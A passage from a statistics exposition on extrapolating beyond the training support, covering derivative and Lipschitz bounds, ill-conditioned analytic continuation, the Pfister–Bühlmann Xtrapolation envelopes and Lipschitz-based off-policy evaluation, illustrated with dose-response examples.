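The support needs interior because the value at a single point doesn't determine the slopes there. If every patient in a study takes two drugs in equal amounts, the support is a line in the plane of possible doses, and the records don't determine the effect of raising one drug alone, even to first order. With several inputs, bounding only the partial derivatives is again too weak, and more so at higher orders. If the partial derivatives of order $q$ are bounded by $M$, the directional derivative of that order can be as large as $Md^{q/2}$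 with $d$ inputs, which is $100M$ for $q = 2$ and 100 inputs.

The table gives the limit for $M = 1$.

| Distance δ | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Half a unit from the data, each extra order helps a great deal. At three units, the second-order limit is worse than the first-order one, and the third order gains nothing on the second. If $M_q$ is the bound on the $q$-th derivative, moving from order $q$ to order $q+1$ lowers the limit only when

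$$\delta < \frac{(q+1)\,M_q}{M_{q+1}}.$$

Setting $M = 1$ at every order is only a convenience, since a change of units multiplies the $q$-th derivative by the $q$-th power of the conversion factor. Few functions have a single $M$ that holds at every order. For those that do, such as the sine, the factorial eventually outgrows $\delta^q$ however large $\delta$ is. At $\delta = 3$ and $q = 10$, the limit is 0.03.

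In the clinic, the response at dose 1 is 10, with slope 10. A second-derivative bound $M$ keeps the response at a later dose $x$ within $M(x-1)^2/2$ of the tangent line, so the best prediction is now the tangent line rather than the last value. With $M = 10$, the response at 1.5 units lies between 13.75 and 16.25. If $K = 10$ also holds, the slope can't rise above 10, and the range narrows to between 13.75 and 15. The response that levels off at 11 would need $M$ to be at least 32.

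Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, build envelopes of this kind for any order and any number of inputs. They expand $f$ around every point of the support and keep the tightest limits. They estimate the size of the derivatives from the data.

The risk bounds carry over too, because the proof of Proposition 4.5 used only the limit on the pointwise error. We can replace $2K\delta$ with $2M\delta^q/q!$ throughout. For $\delta = 0.1$, a derivative bound of 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.5, the excess worst-case risk falls from 0.24 at first order to about 0.01 at second order.

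### The cost of estimating a slope

All this assumes that the analyst knows $f$ exactly on the support, and therefore knows its derivatives. Suppose instead that each of her readings $y$ may be off by up to η. The simplest estimate of the slope at dose 1 compares two readings a step $h$ apart,

$$\hat s = \frac{y(1) - y(1-h)}{h}.$$

Errors in the readings change the estimated slope by at most $2\eta/h$. The curvature of $f$ adds an error of at most $Mh/2$, because the slope can change over the step. Shortening the step raises the first bound and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\eta/M}$, where the two are equal and the estimated slope is correct to within $2\sqrt{\eta M}$.

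Extending the line from the last reading then gives a prediction whose error is at most

$$\eta + 2\sqrt{\eta M}\,\delta + \frac{M\delta^2}{2}.$$

For η = 0.01, $M = 1$ and δ = 0.5, this is $0.01 + 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.235$. With exact data it would be 0.125, so an error of 0.01 in the readings nearly doubles the error in the prediction. Most of the increase comes from error in the slope. Making the readings a hundred times more accurate would make the slope only ten times more accurate.

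No method can give a better guarantee. Consider the function that equals −0.01 for doses up to 0.8 and $-0.01 + (x-0.8)^2/2$ after that. It stays within 0.01 of zero throughout the study, its second derivative never exceeds 1, and it equals 0.235 at 1.5 units. Its second derivative jumps at 0.8, but we can smooth the jump while changing the result as little as we like. If every reading in the study is zero, the true function could be this one or its negative, so any prediction for 1.5 units is wrong by at least 0.235 in one of the two cases.

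The slope limit is a case of an inequality that Edmund Landau proved in the early twentieth century and Andrey Kolmogorov later extended to higher orders. For a function on a half-line, the slope is at most $2\sqrt{m_0 m_2}$, where $m_0$ and $m_2$ bound the function and its second derivative. On the whole line the factor 2 drops to $\sqrt2$, because data on both sides of a point constrain the slope there more tightly. Extrapolation depends on the slope at an edge of the data, where the estimate is least accurate.

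The link between inequalities and estimation is general. *Kolmogorov type inequalities for the Marchaud fractional derivatives on the real line* (2014) explains that the sharp constant in such an inequality immediately gives the smallest possible error in recovering the derivative from inexact values.

Higher derivatives are even harder to recover. *Inequalities for the derivatives* shows that, in general, the $k$-th derivative is at most a constant times $m_0^{(n-k)/n}\,m_n^{k/n}$. An analyst who relies on a bound $M$ on the third derivative needs both slope and curvature at the edge. She can estimate the slope to within order $\eta^{2/3}M^{1/3}$, but the curvature only to within order $\eta^{1/3}M^{2/3}$. To make the curvature estimate ten times more accurate, she needs readings a thousand times more accurate. *Numerical differentiation of functions on the half-line in a weighted uniform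 metric* (2026) finds the same pattern for functions on a half-line, where the best accuracy any procedure can achieve is a fractional power of the data error, and the power shrinks as the order of the derivative rises.

### Analytic functions and exact continuation

An analytic function is the limiting case, in which the analyst has some control over derivatives of every order. Such a function extends from real inputs to complex ones. If the extension exists and stays below $Q$ in absolute value within a distance $R$ of every dose of interest, Cauchy's estimate bounds the $q$-th derivative by $Qq!/R^q$. The bounds may grow very fast with $q$, but in the Taylor bound the factorials cancel:

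$$\frac{2M\delta^q}{q!} = 2Q\left(\frac{\delta}{R}\right)^q.$$

For any δ smaller than $R$, this tends to zero as $q$ grows, so the data determine $f$ exactly up to a distance $R$ past the edge. We can then treat that stretch as known and repeat the argument from its far end, and continuing this way recovers the function everywhere. Karl Weierstrass used a chain of steps like this to define *analytic continuation*.

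It also requires perfect data. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if all we know about an analytic function is its values to within some positive error, however small, there is no limit on its value at any point outside the data.

Chebyshev polynomials show how this happens. The polynomial $T_n$ has degree $n$ and stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1. Outside the interval, for $x > 1$, it equals

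$$T_n(x) = \tfrac12\left[\big(x+\sqrt{x^2-1}\big)^n + \big(x+\sqrt{x^2-1}\big)^{-n}\right].$$

At $x = 1.25$ the square root is 0.75 and the first bracket is $2^n$. So $T_{10}$, which never exceeds 1 on the interval, reaches about 512 a quarter of a unit beyond it. Adding $10^{-6}\,T_n$ to the true function changes no value on the interval by more than a millionth, but it changes the value at 1.25 by 0.0005 for $n = 10$, 0.5 for $n = 20$ and about 550,000 for $n = 40$. All these functions are analytic, and we can't distinguish them from readings on the interval with an error of $10^{-6}$.

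### How boundedness limits the damage

The problem comes from high-degree polynomials, so we need an assumption that keeps their share of $f$ small. The usual one uses a *Bernstein ellipse*, an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1, whose parameter ρ is the sum of its two semi-axes. With ρ = 4, it crosses the positive real axis at $(4 + 1/4)/2 = 2.125$. If $f$ is analytic inside this ellipse and bounded there by 1, then $f$ is a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, $f = \sum_k a_k T_k$, whose coefficients satisfy $|a_k| \le 2 \cdot 4^{-k}$.

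Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, estimate the coefficients up to some degree $n$ by least squares and set the rest to zero. At $x = 1.25$, where $T_k$ is at most $2^k$, the neglected terms add up to at most

$$\sum_{k>n} 2\cdot 4^{-k}\cdot 2^k = 2\cdot 2^{-n}.$$

The terms that remain suffer from noise. If the values on the interval are off by up to ε, each coefficient is off by roughly ε, and the effect at 1.25 is about

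$$\sum_{k\le n} \varepsilon\cdot 2^k \approx 2\varepsilon\cdot 2^n.$$

Raising the degree $n$ reduces the first error and increases the second. The two are equal when $4^n = 1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ this gives $n \approx 10$, and each error is then about 0.002. A data error of $10^{-6}$ therefore leads to a prediction error of order $10^{-3}$, the square root of the data error.

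At other points the power is different. Write $r(x) = (x + \sqrt{x^2-1})/\rho$. Demanet and Townsend prove that the error is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\alpha(x)}$, where

$$\alpha(x) = -\frac{\log r(x)}{\log \rho},$$

apart from a factor $1/(1-r(x))$ and powers of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The last column of the table leaves those factors out.

| x | Power α for ρ = 4 | Error when ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
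| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1.1 | 0.68 | 0.00008 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Demanet and Townsend also show that no other procedure, linear or nonlinear, can achieve a better power. For example, the polynomial $4^{-10}\,T_{10}$ stays below $10^{-6}$ on the interval, and its maximum in the ellipse is just above 0.5, yet it equals 0.0005 at 1.25. No method can distinguish it from zero, so an error of at least 0.0005 is unavoidable there. *Explicit power laws in analytic continuation problems via reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2019) derives the same power in a different way and extends it to complex points inside the ellipse.

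If the errors in the readings can take any values up to ε, taking more readings does not help once there are enough to fit the polynomial stably, which for degree 10 is about 400 equally spaced readings. If the errors are random and independent, they partly average out, so we can replace ε with the noise's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings. The prediction error at 1.25 scales as the square root of this quantity, so halving that error takes about sixteen times as many readings.

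Suppose the drug's effect follows the saturating curve $x/(x+c)$ with $c = 0.5625$, multiplied by some constant. Rescaling the doses from 0–1 to the interval from −1 to 1 moves a dose of 1.5 to the point 2. The curve's only singularity is at the impossible negative dose $-c$, which moves to −2.125 and limits ρ to just under 4. If the analyst assumed only analyticity and boundedness in the ellipse, even readings accurate to a millionth would barely constrain her estimate at dose 1.5. At dose 1.125, she would keep about half her digits of accuracy.

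How far a prediction stays accurate depends on the shape of the region where the function is bounded, as well as its size. In Trefethen's analysis, a function known on the unit disc and bounded on a larger one loses accurate digits gradually with distance. If the function is instead bounded in a half-strip of half-width 1 and known across its end, the number of accurate digits falls by a factor of ten for every 1.47 units from the data. Getting 3 correct digits at a distance of 2π then requires data accurate to about 45,000 digits. Over that distance, the Weierstrass chain divides the number of accurate digits by about 26 million, compared with a best possible factor of 15,000. Trefethen also proves that, outside trivial cases, the power α is below 1, so the prediction error doesn't shrink in proportion to the data error.

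### Extrapolation with many inputs

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, in *Into the danger zone*, extend this theory to functions of many, or even infinitely many, inputs. The training inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The test inputs may follow any distribution on a larger box, in which the $i$-th input ranges from $-\omega_i$ to $\omega_i$. The guarantee covers the largest error anywhere in this box, so it holds even if the test distribution lies entirely outside the training range.

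A sequence of weights $b_1, b_2, \dots \ge 0$ and a number ε (now a measure of smoothness, not of noise) define the class of functions. Each function must be *holomorphic*, meaning differentiable in its complex inputs, and bounded by 1 whenever the $i$-th input lies in a Bernstein ellipse with parameter $\rho_i$, for every choice of parameters that satisfies

$$\sum_i b_i\left(\frac{\rho_i + \rho_i^{-1}}{2} - 1\right) \le \varepsilon.$$

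The bracket is the distance by which the $i$-th ellipse reaches past 1 on the real axis. ε limits the sum of these distances, each weighted by $b_i$. If $b_i$ is small, the function is very smooth in the $i$-th input and the $i$-th ellipse can be large.

The condition for extrapolation uses the same function that governs the growth of Chebyshev polynomials, $\zeta(\omega) = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2-1}$. Choose a number $p$ between 0 and 1 and set $r_i = \zeta(\omega_i)^{2/p-1}$. The condition has two parts:

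$$\sum_i (b_i r_i)^p < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i b_i (r_i - 1) < \varepsilon.$$

(The first sum must stay finite even after we replace each term $b_i r_i$ with the largest of itself and all later terms.) The first part requires later inputs to matter less and less. The second requires the enlarged box to fit within the budget. Given $m$ training records, some polynomial method then has, with high probability, an error of at most a constant times

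$$\left(\frac{m}{\log^4 m}\right)^{1-1/p} + \frac{\|e\|_2}{\log^2 m},$$

where $\|e\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the records. A smaller $p$ gives a faster rate, but it raises every $r_i$ and so shrinks the box.

For example, suppose all the test ranges are equal and the budget ε is three times the sum of the $b_i$. The condition is then $\zeta(\omega) < 4^{p/(2-p)}$, provided the weights decrease fast enough for the chosen $p$. The rates in the table omit logarithms.

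| p | Error falls like | Largest test range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $m^{-0.11}$ | ±1.72 |
| 2/3 | $m^{-0.5}$ | ±1.25 |
| 0.5 | $m^{-1}$ | ±1.11 |
| 0.4 | $m^{-1.5}$ | ±1.06 |

The test ranges can even grow without limit from one input to the next. If $b_i$ is a small enough multiple of $i^{-3}$ and $\omega_i = \sqrt i$, so that the hundredth input can range from −10 to 10, the error still falls almost as fast as $m^{-0.75}$, compared with almost as fast as $m^{-2}$ inside the training range.

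### Why the error can keep falling

Adcock and colleagues multiply the training error by a constant to account for the shift, whereas the Wasserstein bounds add a fixed penalty. For a class of models, they define the *distribution shift constant* Δ as the largest ratio between the maximum difference of two models on the test box and their root mean squared difference on the training distribution. If the class contains a model $g$ close to $f$ on both the test box and the training distribution, applying the triangle inequality twice shows that the test error of $\hat f$ is at most Δ times its training error, plus Δ times the training error of $g$, plus the test error of $g$. The test error of $\hat f$ therefore goes to zero when all three terms do.

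For polynomials of degree $n$ in one input, Δ can be about as large as $\zeta(\omega)^n$, which is $2^n$ at ω = 1.25. To keep Δ small, the proof uses only small sets of polynomials. With at most $k$ of them, chosen to suit the weights and the box, Δ is at most $\sqrt k$, and some combination of them still approximates $f$ with an error of order $k^{1-1/p}$.

Adcock and colleagues call the result a "blessing of high dimensionality". With one input, the error inside the training range falls exponentially as the degree rises, but keeping Δ at $\sqrt k$ means giving up that exponential rate for a power of $k$. With infinitely many inputs, the error inside the training range already follows a power law, and extrapolating to a box with equal sides keeps the same power. The name is a little generous, since extra inputs close the gap by slowing convergence inside the training range, not by making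 extrapolation more accurate in absolute terms.

For boxes with equal sides, the rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, but those factors matter. With natural logarithms, $m/\log^4 m$ doesn't rise above 1 until $m$ is about 5,500, and below that the formula gives no guarantee.

Noise is a more serious limit. If each of $m$ readings may be off by up to $\chi$, then $\|e\|_2$ can reach $\chi\sqrt m$, and beyond some sample size the guarantee gets worse with more data. With the best choice of $m$, the error is of order $\chi^{(1/p-1)/(1/p-1/2)}$. For $p = 2/3$ this is $\sqrt\chi$, so readings accurate to $10^{-6}$ again give predictions accurate to about $10^{-3}$. The exponent is below 1 even without extrapolation, which Adcock and colleagues suspect is an artefact of their method. They have in mind small, bounded errors, such as those from a numerical solver. For clinical records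 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the noise term grows with the sample size and the bound is useless.

### Experiments with and without the theory

The polynomial method in the theorem is impractical because it may have to fit a huge number of candidate sets and keep the best. A second theorem gives the same rate for neural networks, but the networks are handcrafted to imitate the polynomials, and most of their weights can take only certain fixed values. Both methods also require the test box in advance, though not the weights $b_i$ or the budget ε. The experiments use ordinary methods that are given none of this information, so they test whether the predicted behaviour is common rather than the theorems.

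The closest comparison comes from Adcock and colleagues, who fitted polynomials adaptively to a product of simple fractions in 32 inputs. The function is analytic on any box with sides below ±3. The theory predicts convergence only up to about ±1.34, but the error kept falling at ±1.6 and ±1.8. The theory's condition therefore looks stricter than necessary, at least for this function.

The wing-weight formula has ten inputs. After rescaling, it is analytic on a box whose half-width is between 2.1 and 9 in nine inputs and unlimited in the tenth, where the experiment capped it at 10. Each test box extended a fixed fraction θ of the way from the training box to this largest box. Adcock and colleagues trained a standard network with 15 hidden layers of 150 units on 10 to 1,280 exact values of the formula, and repeated each run 30 times. For every θ, the squared error on the test box fell roughly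 as a power of the sample size, and it fell more slowly for larger θ.

They report that, for a similar formula describing an electronic circuit, the error fell like $m^{-0.4}$ inside the training range and like $m^{-0.19}$ on a test box of ±1.3. Halving the error therefore takes about 6 times as much data inside the training range and 38 times as much on the test box. For another similar formula, which describes a piston, the power dropped from 0.44 inside the training range to 0.21 on a test box of ±1.4.

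In the Navier–Stokes experiment, the input is a function, the initial vorticity (local spin) of a two-dimensional fluid, and the output is the vorticity over the next 50 units of time. The team trained a Fourier neural operator, a network that maps functions to functions, on 150 to 4,800 simulated flows. The training flows started from random fields of a given smoothness, and the test flows started from rougher ones. The error again fell as a power of the sample size at every level of roughness, but more slowly for rougher fields.

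This is weaker evidence about extrapolation than it seems. The random fields were Gaussian, which the theory excludes because it requires training inputs with bounded ranges. On the simulation's finite grid, a Gaussian field of this type can take any value, so the rough test fields lie inside the training support and δ is zero, although such fields were very rare in training. A third experiment did use a different kind of input. A network that predicts fluid pressure in a porous material was trained on smoothly varying materials, and its error on materials made of sharply separated pieces still fell, though slowly.

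In both network experiments, $m/\log^4 m$ stays below 1 at every sample size, so the theorems do not explain the measured rates. But the results show that standard networks can keep improving well outside their training range when the target is a smooth formula or a physical solver and the data contain almost no noise.

### The assumptions behind the result

Analyticity contributes most to the guarantee, because it rules out the smooth-bump rivals. But analyticity alone would still permit the Chebyshev example, so the guarantee also needs the bound of 1 on a complex region that extends past the test box. This bound is an assumption about $f$ where the analyst has no data. With many inputs, the function must also depend less and less on the later ones. Adcock and colleagues take their examples from engineering and physics, where many models have these properties because their outputs are known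 to be analytic in their parameters.

If a drug becomes toxic above a threshold dose, its dose-response function may not be analytic at that threshold. Theory that assumes analyticity then gives no error limit beyond the doses studied, but a gradient bound still limits the error to $2K\delta$.

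## Where does the bound come from, and can data confirm it?

A derivative bound outside the support is an assumption. Training data can show that a proposed bound is too small, but not that it is large enough. Some analysts therefore assume that the study contains the most extreme slopes. Others try a range of bounds to see how large the bound must be before their conclusion changes.

### Refuting a bound

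Suppose the analyst in the clinic proposes $K = 8$. The response rises by 10 points per unit within the study, so she knows this bound is wrong. Bounds of 10, 50 and 1,000 are all consistent with the data, but the data can't confirm any of them. For any such bound, the smooth-bump construction gives a function with the same values on the support and a slope that exceeds the bound outside it. For the same reason, no automatic rule can guarantee a valid bound from the records. Any such rule would return the same number for the original function and the modified one, and that number would be too small for one of them.

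Noise makes even refutation harder. Take two patients whose doses differ by 0.001 units, and let the noise in each response have standard deviation 0.5. Their responses typically differ by about 0.7, which looks like a slope of 700. The analyst has to allow for this before she compares records. If no reading is off by more than $\varepsilon_{\max}$, two records refute $K$ only when

$$|y - y'| > K\,|x - x'| + 2\varepsilon_{\max}.$$

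For example, responses of 4 and 9 at doses 0.4 and 0.9 suggest a slope of 10. But if each response can be off by up to $\varepsilon_{\max} = 1$, the true average slope could be as low as 6, so the data rule out only bounds below 6.

With hidden confounding, the data may not refute a proposed bound even if it is wrong, because a steep slope in the records does not mean that $f$ is steep. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) addresses this with two Lipschitz constants that the analyst must specify in advance, one for the outcome and one for the way treatments are assigned. Without such a restriction, the only limits on the outcome of a treatment that nobody received are the lowest and highest outcomes possible.

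### Assuming that the study contains the extremes

Pfister and Bühlmann assume that $f$ is no more extreme outside the support than inside it. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the support and $\mathcal{X}$ for the whole region of interest. For each direction $v$, let

$$m(v) = \inf_{x \in \mathcal{D}} D_v^q f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad M(v) = \sup_{x \in \mathcal{D}} D_v^q f(x)$$

be the lowest and highest values of the $q$-th directional derivative on the support. A function $g$ is *q-th derivative dominated* by $f$ if $m(v) \le D_v^q g(x) \le M(v)$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$ and every unit vector $v$. The assumption is that $f$ is dominated by itself. If the support fills the whole region, this requires only that $f$ has $q$ continuous derivatives.

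The analyst no longer has to supply a number, because the training distribution determines $m$ and $M$. To get limits on $f(x)$, she takes a Taylor expansion around each support point $z$, puts the most extreme derivative into the last term, and keeps the tightest result. With $r = \|x - z\|$ and $v$ pointing from $z$ to $x$,

$$u_q(x) = \inf_{z \in \mathcal{D}} \left\{ \sum_{k=0}^{q-1} D_v^k f(z)\,\frac{r^k}{k!} + M(v)\,\frac{r^q}{q!} \right\},$$

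$$\ell_q(x) = \sup_{z \in \mathcal{D}} \left\{ \sum_{k=0}^{q-1} D_v^k f(z)\,\frac{r^k}{k!} + m(v)\,\frac{r^q}{q!} \right\}.$$

The first part of their Theorem 1 states that every function that agrees with $f$ on the support and is dominated by $f$ lies between $\ell_q$ and $u_q$. This follows from Taylor's theorem, in the same way as the limits for a known bound.

These limits can be much narrower than those from a gradient bound, because they keep the sign of the slope. In the clinic, the slope is 10 throughout the study, so $m = M = 10$ and both first-order limits at 1.5 units equal 15, whereas a gradient bound of $K = 10$ gave a range from 5 to 15. If the slope had varied between 8 and 12 in the study, with the same response of 10 at dose 1, the first-order limits would be 14 and 16.

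So the assumption rules out a drug whose effect levels off at 11, only because no levelling off occurred at lower doses. This is a strong assumption for a dose-response curve, since many drugs level off. It is more plausible when the study already covers both the steep and the flat parts of the curve.

### Two functions that fail in opposite ways

The analyst also has to choose the order $q$. Consider $x^2$, observed from 0 to 1, and $\sin x$, observed from 0 to π.

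| Function and test point | True value | First-order limits | Second-order limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ at 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 to 2 | 2.25 to 2.25 |
| $\sin x$ at 3π/2 | −1 | −1.57 to 1.57 | −2.80 to −1.57 |

The slope of $x^2$ lies between 0 and 2 on the support, $[0, 1]$. If those bounds also held outside the support, the function's value at $x = 1.5$ would lie between 1 and $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. The true value, 2.25, is higher because the slope exceeds 2 beyond the support. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the upper and lower second-order bounds both equal the true value.

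The sine's slope already takes both of its extreme values, −1 and 1, on the support, between 0 and π. The first-order limits are therefore correct, but they are useless because they are wider than the sine's range. The second-order limits are narrower but wrong. The sine's second derivative stays between −1 and 0 on the support, so these limits assume that the sine never curves upwards. Under that assumption, its value at 3π/2 could be no higher than −π/2, or about −1.57, which is where the tangent at π leads. The sine actually starts to curve upwards at π, and its value at 3π/2 is −1.

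An analyst who knew each function perfectly on its support still could not tell which order to trust. For the sine, data covering the range from 0 to 2π would help, because the support would then include both extremes of the second derivative and the second-order limits would be valid everywhere.

### The midpoint and its exception

Pfister and Bühlmann state in Proposition 1 that the midpoint of the two limits has the smallest worst-case mean squared error. The reason is the same as for a known gradient bound, but the first-order midpoint no longer stays at the last response past the end of a one-dimensional study. It continues in a straight line whose slope is the average of the lowest and highest slopes in the study.

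The proposition relies on the second part of Theorem 1, which states that, on a closed and bounded region, dominated functions can come arbitrarily close to each limit. This is correct for $q = 1$ but fails for $q = 2$ when the support has a gap.

Suppose a study covers doses from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4. At doses 1 and 3 the response and its slope are both zero, and within the study the second derivative ranges from −1 to 3. At dose 2, one unit from each edge, the formulas give limits of −0.5 and 1.5, with a midpoint of 0.5. But a function whose second derivative stays at 3 from dose 1 to dose 2 climbs too fast to return to zero with zero slope by dose 3. The values actually possible at dose 2 run from −0.375 to 0.375. A function reaches the highest by curving upwards for a quarter of a unit and then downwards until dose 2, with the mirror image on the other side. The supposedly optimal prediction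 of 0.5 is therefore outside the range of possible values.

The limits are still valid here, but wider than necessary. The paper's experiments all use $q = 1$, so this error doesn't affect them.

### The extrapolation score

Pfister and Bühlmann also use the width of the envelope to measure how much a prediction depends on extrapolation. Their *extrapolation score* divides it by the standard deviation of the noise:

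$$S(x) = \frac{u_q(x) - \ell_q(x)}{\mathrm{sd}(Y - f(X))}.$$

A score of 0 means that the assumption determines $f(x)$ exactly, and a score of 1 means that the width equals one standard deviation of the noise. The score can be more informative than distance from the support. For example, if the response depends only on dose, a patient much older than anyone in the study is far from the support, but her score is still 0 if her dose is in the tested range.

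However, the score measures only the uncertainty that remains if the assumption is true. For the clinic's straight line, it is zero at every dose, including doses at which the drug might be toxic.

### Estimating the limits from records

The formulas require derivatives of $f$, and popular regression methods estimate these badly. For instance, a random forest averages many decision trees, so its predictions are step functions, with a slope of zero almost everywhere. The procedure that Pfister and Bühlmann propose, called Xtrapolation, works with any regression method because it uses only the fitted values at the training inputs. For $q = 1$ it has five steps:

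1. Fit the regression and record its prediction at each training input.
2. For each input variable, grow a random forest on these predictions. The forest splits the records into groups in which a quadratic in that variable fits well. Records that often land in the same group get a high weight for each other.
3. Around each record, fit a quadratic using these weights, with an optional penalty that keeps the derivatives of similar records close together. The linear coefficient is the estimated partial derivative.
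4. For a new input $x$ and each training input $z$, calculate the change from $z$ to $x$ using the estimated gradient of every record in turn. Add the smallest and the largest of these changes to the prediction at $z$.
5. Take the highest of the resulting lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. If they cross, replace both with their average.

Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the estimated limits converge to the true ones if the derivative estimates converge uniformly on the support and the records fill the support. They do not prove that the forest-based estimates converge uniformly. The procedure handles higher-order derivatives only for a single input, because with several inputs it would need a separate forest for each of many directions.

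Estimation error can be expected to produce small crossings, where the lower limit exceeds the upper, but a large crossing is evidence that the assumption is false. Suppose the response is 0 for all doses from 0 to 1 and 1 for all doses from 2 to 3. Every slope in the study is zero, so the assumption implies that $f$ is constant, but $f$ rises from 0 to 1. With exact derivatives, the lower limit is 1 and the upper limit is 0 at every dose, and the procedure returns 0.5 with a score of zero, even for doses inside the study. Checking for large crossings before averaging the limits therefore tests the assumption without extra data.

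### Simulations and hidden ranges

In their simulations, Pfister and Bühlmann drew 50 data sets for each of six sample sizes, from 100 to 1,600, with either 2 or 8 inputs. Each input ranged from −2 to 2, with one of the four unit intervals missing. The response was piecewise linear in the first input and did not depend on the others. The slope in the missing interval always equalled the slope in one of the other intervals, so the assumption was true by construction.

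The estimated limits became more accurate with larger samples when the underlying regression was a random forest, a support vector machine or a neural network, but not when it was a straight line, which cannot fit the bends inside the support. Outside the support, the plain regressions' predictions differed, but the midpoints of their envelopes were similar.

Half of the test points lay outside the support. When the team sorted the points by distance to the nearest record, the error rose sharply after the first half. When they sorted by the score, the error stayed low for about three quarters of the points. Some of the points outside the support are easy to predict because the missing interval lies between two others and has the steepest slope in the study, so only a straight line fits across the gap. These results show that the estimator works when the assumption holds, but they can't show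 how often it holds.

Two real data sets provide a better test. One is used to predict the dry mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area, and the other to predict the age of abalone, a type of shellfish, from sex, size and weight. Pfister and Bühlmann sorted the trees by crown area and the abalone by shell length, cut each data set into eight blocks, and hid one block at a time. They then computed intervals meant to contain 80% of the hidden responses. To allow for extrapolation, they applied the lower limit to the estimated 10th percentile of the response and the upper limit to the 90th.

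With random splits, the standard and adjusted intervals both had about the right coverage. When the team held out whole blocks, the standard intervals contained too few of the responses in some blocks, while the adjusted intervals kept their coverage but were somewhat too wide. The two types performed alike for records with low extrapolation scores, and the difference grew with the score. At high scores, the standard intervals' coverage fell below 80%, while the adjusted intervals' coverage stayed near or above 80%.

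The paper treats this as evidence that the assumption holds in both data sets, although it also calls the assumption uncheckable. The result does support the assumption, but only to a limited extent. Only two of the eight blocks lie at the ends of the range, and the other six are gaps with data on both sides, where extrapolation is easier. Wide intervals can also keep their coverage when some derivatives fall outside the assumed bounds. Every hidden tree came from the data set, so the experiment did not test the assumption on trees larger than any in it.

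### Decisions that nobody has tried

The same problem arises in evaluating a decision policy, a rule that chooses an action for each person, using records from a different policy. A policy's value is the average outcome it would produce. If the old policy never gave some people a certain action, the records contain no outcomes for those people under that action.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, bound the missing part by assuming a Lipschitz constant $L$ for each action's expected outcome. Here the smoothness is across people: two people with similar characteristics have similar expected outcomes under the same action. Let $\hat\mu$ be a regression fitted to the people who could have received the action under the old policy. For a person with characteristics $x_i$ who could not have, the expected outcome is at least

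$$\max_j \{\hat\mu(x_j) - L\,d(x_i, x_j)\},$$

where $j$ runs over the people who could have, and $d$ is the distance between characteristics. This is the lower limit of the first-order envelope. The policy's lower bound averages it over all such people, weighted by the probability that the new policy gives them the action. If outcomes have a natural minimum, such as zero clicks, the bound can use that too.

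Khan and colleagues show that imposing the Lipschitz condition between pairs of people without data does not tighten the bounds, so the analyst can avoid the large optimisation problem this would require. By the triangle inequality, a limit passed on through another person without data is never tighter than the limit taken directly from someone with data.

They tested the method on a yeast data set with 1,299 records. The "action" is a guess at which of four classes a record belongs to, and the outcome is 1 if the guess is right. The old policy never made a guess if the new policy gave it a probability below 5%. The table shows how often the interval contained the true value, to within 0.01, over 10,000 samples of each size. The intervals in the bottom row are based only on the fact that outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

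| L | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 77.2% | 89.7% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 82.0% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| No limit | 75.0% | 86.1% | 95.6% | 99.2% |

The sudden drops happen because the fitted regression is steeper than $L$, which leaves no interval to report. With $L = 2$, the regression stayed within the bound in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 records, but in only 10.6% of samples of 10,000. An analyst with 5,000 records would have had no reason to doubt the bound. The experiment did not rule out the larger values of $L$ at any sample size, but a larger sample still might.

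Part of the drop may come from the regression method. Khan and colleagues used logistic regression with a standard penalty on large coefficients. The penalty matters less as the sample grows, so the fitted function can become steeper even though the true function stays the same. They warn that the observed slope depends on the choice of regression.

Khan and colleagues' second example uses visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site chose the featured article at random from a pool. They took one hour of data and pretended that Yahoo had shown only the more promising half of the articles to users who scored 0.5 or less on one characteristic. They then estimated the click rate for policies with a lower cut-off, under which some of these users would see the other articles too. The last column compares the interval for $L = 1$ with the one that assumes only that click probabilities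 lie between 0 and 1.

| New cut-off | Visits with untried articles | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |

As the cut-off falls, more users lack data and those users are farther from the ones who have it, so the Lipschitz assumption helps less. Because the original articles were chosen at random, the team could compare the results with a direct estimate of each policy's click rate. The regression alone overestimated the click rate. The intervals for larger values of $L$ consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval of the direct estimate.

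### How large would the bound have to be?

Khan and colleagues advise analysts to decide first what result would justify using the policy, then find the largest $L$ at which the data still guarantee that result, rather than commit to one value of $L$. In the Yahoo example, a company might adopt the policy with cut-off 0.3 only if the policy's click rate is at least 4.5%. The data guarantee this as long as $L$ is at most 0.5, so the company has to judge whether 0.5 is a plausible bound.

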